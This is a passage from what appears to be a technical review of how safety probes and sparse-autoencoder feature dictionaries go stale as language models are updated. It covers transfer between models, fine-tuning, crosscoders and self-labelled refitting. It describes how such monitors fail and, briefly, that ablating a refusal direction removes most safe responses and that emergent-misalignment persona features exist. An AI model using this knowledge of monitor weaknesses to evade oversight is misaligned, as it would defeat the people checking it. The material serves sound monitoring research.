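| Correct option (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
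| Correct solution (MATH) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Transferred probes kept 85% of their above-chance AUC for safety, 88% for mathematics, 91% for the correct trivia option and 99% for the option the model was about to choose. Matching dimensions alone do not explain this. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, so an ordinary probe can run on either. But when probes were moved between them on the trivia tasks, ordinary probes averaged an AUC of 0.48 and reference-based ones averaged 0.94.

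The last column assumes that the team has labelled data for several models. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos used the probe that had transferred best among the others. A team replacing its only model has just one old probe, so it can't choose. The average single probe had an AUC of 0.811 on BeaverTails, 0.816 on Toxic-chat and 0.752 on MATH, which is 69% to 84% of the above-chance AUC.

The most striking result comes from three sizes of Llama, with probes that predict the correct option on MMLU questions.

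| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe developed on the 1-billion-parameter model did almost as well on the 70-billion-parameter model as a probe trained on that model. A probe developed on the larger model performed near chance on the smaller one. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the small model's probe uses features that larger models also have, while probes from larger models use distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

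Oddly, though, the 1B probe did much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model. One possible explanation is that it mostly detects which option the model favours. Since the 70B model usually favours the right one, such a probe would appear to detect truth. This would matter for safety, because a probe that follows the model's choice cannot detect the model's mistakes. The trivia results fit this explanation fairly well. Across 36 combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between a model's own accuracy and the AUC of probes transferred to it was 0.98.

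### Where transfer fails

The weak TruthfulQA result comes mainly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of the two-option questions correctly. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.46 on Llama-3.2-3B, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well, so the information was present but in a form that the other models' probes could not read.

Transfer also failed for mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that Bakker and Louizos kept out of development. Transferred probes scored 0.524, while a native probe scored 0.787. GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics tests with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks. This design may have caused the failure, but other differences in architecture and training could also explain it. On trivia, probes transferred to GPT-OSS very well.

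Safety probes had mixed results on model families outside the original pool. On Toxic-chat, the transferred probe scored 0.876 on OLMo-3, close to the native probe's 0.896, but 0.726 on Gemma 3, where the native probe scored 0.869. On BeaverTails, the transferred probe scored 0.63 on Gemma 3 and 0.575 on GPT-OSS. These two scores are very uncertain because only about ten of Gemma 3's 200 test replies and three of GPT-OSS's were unsafe.

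As with other repairs, the AUC understates the loss at strict thresholds. At a 10% false-positive rate on BeaverTails, a probe trained on the same model caught 82% of unsafe replies, while a transferred one caught 63.5% and so missed twice as many. On Toxic-chat, recall fell from 66% to 53%. A service that can tolerate only 1% false positives would probably lose more recall. These figures hold only if the team has reset the threshold for the new model.

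The reference examples also have to cover the kind of data the probe will be used on. When both the model and the dataset changed, a probe trained on BeaverTails, which consists of curated prompts, scored 0.651 on Toxic-chat, which consists of real conversations. A probe trained on Toxic-chat scored 0.796 on BeaverTails. Test inputs were slightly farther from their nearest reference example when the probe moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, at 69 degrees on average compared with 68 in the other direction. Coverage can't fully explain the difference in scores, because mixing reference examples from both datasets did not reliably help. In a variant of the method, mixing made the scores in the two directions more equal, but the average AUC after choosing the best source probe fell from 0.750 to 0.704.

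Adding more reference examples did not reliably help either. Moschella and colleagues found that a larger set improved image classification with a fixed network, but in the trivia tests, 100 examples worked about as well as 400. On two-option TruthfulQA, 100 worked slightly better.

To predict whether a probe would transfer, Bakker and Louizos checked whether the reference examples lay at similar distances from one another in the two models, which a team can measure without labels. Agreement between these distances had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the transferred probes' AUC, so a team still needs some labelled cases from the new model to find out whether the probe works.

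### After a fine-tune

Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test of stale probes. They trained probes on two Qwen2.5 models with 315 XSTest prompts, which also served as the reference examples. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA to refuse unsafe requests, and tested the probes on the other 135 prompts. They read six layers, and the table gives the range of average losses in AUC over four kinds of fine-tune.

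| Model | Ordinary probes, one layer each | Reference-based probes, one layer each | Reference-based probe, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The probe on joined layers stayed below Duan's limit of 0.05 on average in every setting. The cancellation of rotations can't explain this, because these tests compared each new representation x with the *old* model's vectors for the reference examples, which don't rotate with x. With those vectors fixed, the mixture Σⱼ vⱼ aⱼ/‖aⱼ‖ in the formula above is constant, so a probe on cosines is an ordinary frozen probe. The equivalence is only approximate for the probes in the table, which use angles instead of cosines.

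Bakker and Louizos followed the theory and ran the reference examples through the updated model, with mixed results. On the 7B model, the single-layer probes' losses roughly halved. With joined layers, the 7B losses hardly changed, but the 3B losses rose after the two larger fine-tunes, from 0.033 to 0.058 and from 0.036 to 0.065.

Most of the benefit may therefore come from joining the layers. The update tests did not include the natural control, an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers. The ordinary probes' losses are also averages over six fixed layers, and a probe on a well-chosen layer would probably lose much less.

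### Do capable models converge on one geometry?

Relative representations work only to the extent that two models arrange inputs similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that this similarity grows with capability. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between inputs in their representations become more alike, even though one kind of model processes images and the other text. The hypothesis is that these models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If so, methods based on reference examples should work better as models improve.

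Bakker and Louizos found some direct evidence that models share structure. They hid the identities of 600 reference examples and tried to match them between two models using only the distances among the examples. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Models from the same family agreed most, but matching across families still recovered 5% to 10%.

It is harder to establish whether the similarity increases with capability, because the usual measures favour large models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. First, with many coordinates and few inputs, some coordinates of unrelated models correlate by chance. For measures such as CKA, this chance similarity is roughly proportional to the ratio of coordinates to inputs. Second, researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models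 have more pairs to choose from.

Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that its representation of one picture lines up with the other model's representation of an unrelated caption. They recompute the best-matching score after each shuffle and take τ, the value that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw similarity of 0.40 with τ = 0.30 becomes 0.14.

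They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A different measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its chance level is about 1% whatever the models' width, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The models increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence is limited to these local neighbourhoods. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the overlap of nearest neighbours.

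The dispute is still open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the way Gröger and colleagues correct for taking the best of many layers may have made the global trend disappear. They consider global convergence neither established nor refuted. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so contrasts between them are hard to interpret.

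Agreement on nearest neighbours is limited evidence for reference-based probes, because a probe uses the actual angles to hundreds of reference examples, most of them far from the input. Two models could agree on every nearest neighbour and still differ considerably in the angles the probe uses.

Some of the similarity may also come from shared architecture rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer, and it was strongest on problems the models failed to solve. This suggests that a probe for a property of the request should transfer more easily than one for the quality of the model's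 reasoning. The failure on GPT-OSS fits that prediction, but the good transfer of mathematics probes among the other four models does not.

Philosophical critics object to inferring shared content from similar geometry. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different sources align, but argues that the reality behind the data is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what determines the content of a representation. If an internal state responds both to harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound alarming, it could represent harm or the broader category "harmful or alarming". Similarity measures can't distinguish between these possibilities. Two models might match perfectly because both confuse harm with alarming language,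 and a probe would then transfer between them without loss but make the same mistakes on both. Showing that models converge on value-relevant concepts would therefore require another kind of evidence.

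## Following individual features from checkpoint to checkpoint

A harm probe's AUC can fall because the model has moved the concept of harm, split it, merged it with a related concept or dropped it, and the AUC alone does not show which. A fresh probe can test only for properties that someone has labelled, so it would not reveal that version 2 has begun to distinguish injuring people from acting against their will. To detect such changes, researchers try to list a representation's *features* and follow them from one checkpoint to the next. Each feature is a direction that responds to a recognisable property of the input.

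### Dictionaries of features

A representation of 2,048 numbers probably encodes far more than 2,048 properties. Only a few of them are present in any one input, so the model can give them overlapping directions without too much confusion. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover these directions without labels. From a representation x it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

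where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f has one entry per feature, often tens of thousands in all. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the direction of feature i. When fᵢ is above zero, the feature "fires" and adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second, the *sparsity penalty*, keeps the number of firing features small. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features. The resulting set of directions is a *dictionary*, and people name its entries by reading the texts on which each one fires most strongly.

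A dictionary is a readout too, so it can go stale like a probe.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A team could train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint, but feature 512 in one would have no connection with feature 512 in the other. Lindsey and colleagues introduced *crosscoders* in 2024 to avoid this problem. A crosscoder reads the same input's representation from every checkpoint c at once and produces one shared list of features:

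f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc).

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which turns the shared list into a reconstruction of that checkpoint's representation. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties of all the checkpoints. Feature i therefore has one firing pattern but a separate direction for each checkpoint, dᵢ¹ and dᵢ² if there are two. The lengths of these vectors, their *decoder norms*, give a simple measure of where the feature belongs:

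rᵢ = ‖dᵢ²‖ / (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖).

A value near 0 means only the first checkpoint uses the feature, a value near 1 means only the second does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, the danger feature would have direction (1, 0) in version 1 and (0, 1) in version 2. The two vectors have equal length, so r is 0.5 and the model has kept the feature. The angle between them shows that the feature has moved. If version 2 had dropped danger, the second vector would shrink to zero. A split of "could hurt someone" into injury and acting against someone's will might appear as two features that share a direction in version 1 but not in version 2, or as one feature that only version 1 uses and two that only version 2 uses.

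### Features that appear, vanish and merge during training

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, three language models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around sharp changes in the models' representations or in their accuracy at subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and took its input from the middle layer.

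For each feature, one study estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. These shares were more reliable than decoder norms, which can show that a feature is present but not that the model relies on it for the task. In one comparison of two early Pythia checkpoints, the shares had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the effects of actually removing features, against 0.32 for the norms.

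The table gives the shares for some of these features after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training for Pythia, and after 6, 55 and 341 billion for BLOOM.

| Model | What the feature responds to | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Pythia | Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Pythia | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
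| BLOOM | Main verbs, in English only | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM | "Boss", in five languages | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| BLOOM | Proper nouns, in six languages | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Pythia's early features mostly detected particular pieces of words, and later ones detected grammatical classes. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so features can still be changing when a benchmark score is stable.

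In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues describe single-language features merging into multilingual ones, but their evidence is indirect. They took the ten most important features for number agreement in each language and counted how many two languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap dipped at the second checkpoint and was clearly higher at the third. Hindi mostly shared punctuation features with the others. The languages came to share more features, but the count can't show whether a particular English verb feature became multilingual.

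Crosscoders generally worked less well when the checkpoints were far apart. The next table compares the closest and most distant pairs for each model. *Dead features* are features that never fired on the test data. *Added loss* is the increase in next-word prediction error when the reconstruction replaces a checkpoint's own representation.

| Model | Training tokens | Dead features | Added loss, earlier checkpoint | Added loss, later checkpoint |
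|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million and 1 billion | 9 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pythia | 4 and 286 billion | 9 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| OLMo | 2 and 4 billion | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| OLMo | 33 and 3,048 billion | 425 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | 550 million and 6 billion | 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| BLOOM | 55 and 341 billion | 12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

An added loss of 0.48 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 38%. Distance may not be the only cause, because the most distant pairs also contain the most fully trained checkpoints. Those predict text better, so a poor reconstruction can raise their loss more.

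### Moving a dictionary to a larger model

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so it would help to reuse one. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved dictionaries between models of different sizes with the same kind of linear map they used for steering vectors. They fitted one map, D, from the large model to the small one and another, U, in the opposite direction. A representation from the large model goes through D, then the small model's dictionary, then U. Apart from the offsets, this is equivalent to a new dictionary with encoder W_enc D and decoder U W_dec.

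The moved dictionaries were much worse than the originals. Moving a dictionary from the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised the share of variance left unexplained from 0.21 to 0.42, and moving one between two small Pythia models raised it from 0.17 to 0.52. This is partly because the small model has fewer dimensions, so its dictionary can describe only that many dimensions of the larger space. A moved dictionary was still a useful starting point for training a new one. On the larger Pythia model, it reduced the computation needed to explain around 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%.

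Chen and colleagues also transferred probes that read between 1 and 50 dictionary features. In the Pythia pair, the old probe weights worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those for code and language. Retraining the weights on the same features matched the performance of the larger model's own dictionary. The features had therefore kept the information, and only the probe's weights were out of date.

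Features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. To identify the structural ones, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure, then looked for features that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list. Harm features are tied to meaning, so a good average score for a transferred dictionary is weak evidence that they still work.

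### Features that stay but fire on different inputs

Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries trained on base models usually work on the corresponding chat models, and attributed this to the similarity of the two models' representations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The dictionaries transferred, with reconstruction only 7% to 9% worse. Most of the loss came from switching to chat data, and only 2% to 3% from switching models.

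But for about 13% to 17% of tokens, the base and chat models' vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The dictionary still reconstructed the chat model's vectors for these tokens, using a partly different set of features. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features that fired in both models by the number that fired in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Since 100 features fire per token, the two models had roughly 18 to 67 in common. These were the tokens on which the models differed most, so the overlap across all tokens is probably higher.

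Refusal is a more direct test for safety. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate the direction known to control refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Removing one built from the base model's 64 features reduced it only to about 70%.

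A monitor that tracked the base model's list would miss 59 of the 64 features that respond most to harm in the chat model, even though the dictionary as a whole still reconstructs well. Some of this difference may come from the prompt format, because only the chat model's prompts used a chat template.

Other studies also suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines models that become broadly malicious after narrow training, such as training on insecure code. Galichin and colleagues summarise it as finding that the "misaligned persona" features behind this behaviour already exist in the base model and that fine-tuning amplifies them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses a crosscoder analysis and reports that training for reasoning repurposes shared features and suppresses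 some that only the base model uses.

How much features change depends on the update. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned a chat model on mathematics and found that the training mainly affected a small subset of features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested existing dictionaries on Gemma 3 1B after removing half of its weights. Pruning with a method called Wanda raised unexplained variance only from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.077 and reduced the average number of firing features from 11.4 to 4.5.

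### When a refitted dictionary spreads a concept out

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, followed dictionaries through five rounds of retraining. In each round, a model learned from text its predecessor had generated, while a control model learned from fresh real text. The original dictionary's reconstruction of the model got worse with every round, relative to its reconstruction of the control. In Gemma-2-2B, this gap was large in a late layer and small in an early one. Fine-tuning the dictionary on each new model removed most of the gap.

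In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, this did not fully restore the individual features. Probes that read only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the control, while probes that read the entire dictionary did about as well. The information had survived but was spread over more features.

Gupte and colleagues show how this can happen in a simplified dictionary with no sparsity penalty. Let the columns of W be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the reconstruction of x is WWᵀx. If a rotation Q mixes the directions, W becomes WQ, and

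(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

The reconstruction is exactly the same, but a concept that used to occupy one feature may now be spread over many. A sparsity penalty discourages such mixing, so this shows only that one measure can change while the other stays the same. In Gemma-2-2B, the refitted dictionaries showed no consistent loss of this kind. The researchers also trained each sequence of models only once, so the Pythia result could be partly due to chance.

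*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that good reconstruction was misleading. Dictionaries trained on fine-tuned models reconstructed better than those trained on base models but were far worse at detecting machine-generated text.

### How a network forgets a feature

Networks trained on one task often lose the ability to do it while learning the next. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains this loss through changes to individual features. One possible cause is *readout misalignment*, in which a feature's vector rotates or changes length and later layers no longer read it correctly. Because this is a coordinate change, a new readout can repair it.

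The other is a loss of *capacity*, a measure of how cleanly the representation separates a feature from the rest. For a feature with vector φᵢ, the capacity is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 each. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.94. Later layers cannot undo this loss.

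In a simplified model, Masip and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent does not change a feature if the new task never activates it. The features most at risk are those that remain active but matter differently to the new task, or not at all. By this reasoning, fine-tuning on data that includes harmful requests, but where harm doesn't affect the correct answer, would endanger a harm feature more than fine-tuning on data where harm never comes up.

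They then trained an image model on ten classes, two at a time, and followed its features with a crosscoder. Accuracy on earlier classes fell and the features' vectors became shorter, while the overlap between features hardly changed. To test for misalignment, the researchers built new classifiers from the features' current directions. The new classifiers restored accuracy for the first pair of classes but barely helped with the others, so fading seems to have been the main cause of the lost accuracy.

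Duan's fresh probes, by contrast, recovered nearly all of the loss from light fine-tuning. But Duan trained those probes on labels, while Masip and colleagues built their classifiers from crosscoder vectors, a weaker way to check whether the information remains. Masip and colleagues call their results preliminary.

### Old features that look new

The usual crosscoder loss can make a feature look new even when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty causes this.

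The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to a model's representation whenever it is present, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length m. That model's part of the loss is

(a − m)² + λm,

which is lowest at m = a − λ/2, or at 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of length 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets reconstructed lengths of 0.8 and 0. The measure r is then 1, and the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

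The second is *latent decoupling*. A shared feature adds f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the penalty. Two separate features that fire on the same inputs, one for each model, add the same amount, f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder can make a concept that never changed look like one that vanished and another that appeared.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's representations. They divide this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. With the usual loss, decoder norms marked 3,176 features as unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and most failed the test.

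A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs largely avoided the problem. It has no penalty on decoder length, and duplicate features take up two of its limited places. Most of its chat-only features passed, including one for harmful requests and one for false statements by the user.

Bayazit and colleagues used the usual penalty, so some features that seemed to appear or vanish in their models may be artefacts. The penalty would also exaggerate how much features fade, because it removes a larger fraction of a short vector than of a long one.

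Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different inputs, because each of its features has a single firing pattern for both models. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that old features commonly change in this way during chat training.

A dictionary also leaves things out. Minder and colleagues found that, over full responses, the part of the chat model's representation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the model's distinctive behaviour as the reconstructed part. In *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, detectors of whether a model had trained on a given document worked less well on the dictionary's reconstruction, but recovered much of the lost signal from what the reconstruction omitted. A concept's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model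 has dropped it.

### Deciding that two features are the same concept

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features. One dictionary may have a single feature where another has several narrower ones, so an apparent split between checkpoints can come from the dictionary rather than the model. A sensible control would be to train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and count how many features seem to appear, vanish or split between them. Only a higher count between checkpoints would be evidence that the model had changed. Masip and colleagues say they have not yet tested how far their results depend on which crosscoder they used.

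Even with a stable dictionary, someone still has to interpret each feature. Bayazit and colleagues named theirs by reading the texts that activated them most. They warn that this method is subjective and that people can easily mistake a feature for a familiar human concept. One of their Pythia features usually activates on the noun "man", but also on the "man" in "manned aircraft".

The same difficulty arises with harm. One of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another fired strongly on a statement of dislike for French people but not at all on a question about how to build a bomb. The two features could represent separate concepts or parts of a single concept of harm. We cannot tell which from decoder norms, because the answer depends on what the person following the concept wants it to cover, as it did with the surgeon's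 request.

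## Refitting the readout as the representation moves

Translation maps, backward-compatible training and reference examples all keep the old readout. A team can instead refit the readout after each update. Developers can then train the model without protecting its old representation, since protecting it can hinder new learning. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image classifier on a series of tasks while replaying stored examples of earlier ones. The network stayed accurate on the first task even though its representation of that task's images kept changing. When Si and Qin added a penalty for changing that representation, it changed less, but the network learned later tasks less well.

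### Labels or the probe's own outputs

To refit from labels, the team keeps a set of labelled inputs, runs them through each new version of the model and trains a new probe. If the probe detects a property of the request, people have to label the set only once, since a question about poisoning someone is as harmful under version 9 as under version 1. If it detects a property of the model, such as whether it answers a question correctly, people have to check each new version's answers, because version 2 may get right a question that version 1 got wrong. In both cases the labels tie the probe to human judgements, but only for the kinds of input that people judged.

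The option that takes less work is to generate labels with the current probe. After an update, the team uses that probe to score unlabelled inputs, then trains the next probe with those scores as labels.

This works well if the classes are far apart. If each update rotates the representation in the earlier two-dimensional example by 30 degrees, the old probe still classifies all four requests correctly after the first update, so a new probe fitted to its answers points exactly along the new danger direction. The same happens after every later update, so the refitted probe can follow the representation through full rotations. A frozen probe fails at the third update, when the total rotation reaches 90 degrees.

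Now suppose that the requests form a single cloud with no gap between the classes. Each request has a danger number and a computers number, which are independent and normally distributed around zero. People call a request harmful if its danger number is positive. The computers number has 1.25 times the variance of the danger number. The model doesn't change, but the team keeps refitting the probe on its own outputs. Each time, it averages the requests the probe flags, subtracts the average of the rest and uses the difference as the new weights.

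For old weights (w₁, w₂), this difference is proportional to

(w₁, 1.25w₂),

because the gap between the two averages along each coordinate is proportional to that coordinate's weight times its variance. Every refit therefore multiplies the ratio w₂/w₁ by 1.25. Suppose the first probe has weights (1, 0.1), a small error of the kind that any finite training set can leave.

| Refits | w₂/w₁ | Agreement with the previous probe | Agreement with people |
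|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 96% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 96% | 74% |
| 15 | 2.84 | 98% | 60% |
| 20 | 8.67 | 99% | 53% |

No refit changes the probe's answer for more than 4% of requests, so comparing each probe with the one before it would not reveal a problem. But after 20 refits the probe mostly detects questions about computers. One refit on human labels would bring its weights back to about (1, 0).

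The wandering depends partly on the fitting method. In this example, least squares would return the old weights each time, so it would neither amplify nor correct the initial error. Each new sample would still add a random error.

### Stable behaviour with a changing neural code

Brains also have to keep reading out representations that change. Neuroscientists call this change *representational drift* when the neural activity that encodes a familiar stimulus or task shifts gradually, over days or weeks, while behaviour stays the same. In *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex*, Morales, Muñoz and Tu (2024) modelled experiments on mice in which the activity pattern for an odour rotated by an average of 1.3 degrees a day, and more slowly if the mice smelled the odour often. In *Representational drift under spontaneous activity*, Yang, Liang and colleagues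 (2025) found that nearly half of the neurons active for a stimulus in mouse visual cortex changed between sessions. The relations between the responses to different stimuli also varied, but stayed within a limited range.

Artificial networks can behave similarly. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) follows the neurons that carry programming constructs such as "if". Only 14% of the neurons carrying a construct after 84 billion tokens of training still did so at the end, yet a linear probe could read the constructs with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at each of three checkpoints. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that when a simple linear network's weights drift without changing the function it computes, a decoder fitted at the start soon stops working.

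There are two main explanations of how behaviour stays stable despite the drift. The drift may be confined to a *null coding space*, the directions in which activity can change without affecting whatever reads it, or the neurons that read the activity may adapt.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, tested both explanations on recordings from the parietal cortex of mice trained to run a virtual maze. They followed 101 to 146 neurons in each of four mice over 7 to 15 days and fitted linear decoders for position, speed and heading. On the day of fitting, a decoder located the mouse with an average error of about 47 cm, compared with about 150 cm for guessing. The error grew with the number of days between fitting and use.

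The first explanation was partly right. A single decoder fitted to all the days together did better than random drift would have allowed, but worse than a separate decoder for each day. Rule and colleagues also measured how closely the drift aligned with two sets of directions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect alignment. The alignment was 0.36 with the directions of ordinary trial-to-trial noise and 0.15 with the directions that carry information about position. The drift therefore followed the noise more closely, but it still changed the informative directions more than random drift would, and a fixed decoder would eventually fail.

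To test adaptation, they used a simple learning rule,

w ← w + η(y − w·x)x,

where x is the neural activity, y is the mouse's true position and η sets the size of each step. When the prediction is too low, the rule raises the weights of the neurons that are active, and when it is too high, it lowers them. Changing the weights by about 10% a day kept the error within 3% of that of the decoder fitted to all days. With 1,238 neurons pooled across mice, less than 4% a day was enough. For simulated random drift, the rule needed changes of 93% a day to do as well.

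The rule requires y, so using it means refitting from labels, and a brain would need a signal to serve as the label. The null space may also explain more than these recordings suggest. *Stability through plasticity* reports simulations in which a fixed linear readout existed but was hard to detect from only part of the population.

### Readouts that correct themselves

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, asked whether a neuron could follow a drifting code without an error signal. They simulated 100 neurons that encode an animal's location on a circular track, and another neuron that reads their activity and fires at one location. Two known mechanisms adjust the reading neuron's weights. *Hebbian learning* strengthens an input that is active when the neuron fires, and *homeostasis* keeps the average and variability of the neuron's firing near fixed targets. If a few inputs change,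 the others still make the neuron fire at the right place, which lets Hebbian learning update the weights on the changed inputs.

Rule and O'Leary changed the inputs one at a time, 200 times in all, enough to replace the whole code twice. The reading neuron kept its location, but with homeostasis alone it eventually switched to a random new one.

Over longer periods, Hebbian learning failed because it favours the directions in which the inputs vary most, which is much the same reason the self-labelled probe above failed. The readout lasted longer when the reading neurons also had a stable internal model of how their activities normally relate. For example, neurons for neighbouring places should fire together, so the network can correct a neuron whose activity doesn't fit that pattern. But the internal model must not drift, and it cannot detect a change that preserves all these relations.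 On the circular track, the entire readout could slowly rotate without disturbing any of them. This did not happen in a T-shaped maze, which has no rotational symmetry.

Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, estimated how well an idealised decoder could do if it received the true stimulus only on the first day. On each later day, it chooses the set of tunings (what each neuron responds to) that maximises

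log P(today's activity | tunings) + log P(tunings | yesterday's estimate).

The first term uses the correlations between neurons. In the example where each neuron prefers one direction, these correlations fix the preferred directions only relative to one another. The overall orientation comes from the previous day's estimate, which may already be wrong. In simulations, this decoder stayed accurate long after a frozen one had fallen to chance, but its errors accumulated and it could also fail.

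The decoder lasted longer with more neurons, and when the tuning of a few neurons jumped instead of the tuning of all of them shifting slightly. A small shift looks like noise, but a large jump is easy to detect, and the decoder can then estimate that neuron's new tuning from the other neurons. It can correct an earlier wrong estimate in the same way, because a neuron with a wrong estimate looks like one whose tuning has just jumped.

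Micou and O'Leary then looked for jumps in mouse recordings. They attributed about 74% of the changes in parietal cortex to jumps, and 58% in visual cortex, where drift is slower. Each figure has a standard error of about 8 points. The difference fits their prediction that faster drift should involve more jumps, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.127). They also suggest, but did not test, that artificial networks might be easier to follow if training concentrated its changes in fewer weights.

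Neural activity alone also makes it hard to distinguish a change in the neural code from a change in the world. A safety team would have the same problem if it reset its probe's threshold every week to flag 1% of live traffic. If attacks grew to 5% of traffic, the extra alarms would look like drift, so the team would raise the threshold, and the probe would then miss at least four in five attacks. Shire and Kim's repair avoids this by resetting the threshold on stored prompts known to be harmless.

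### Keeping a brain–computer cursor working

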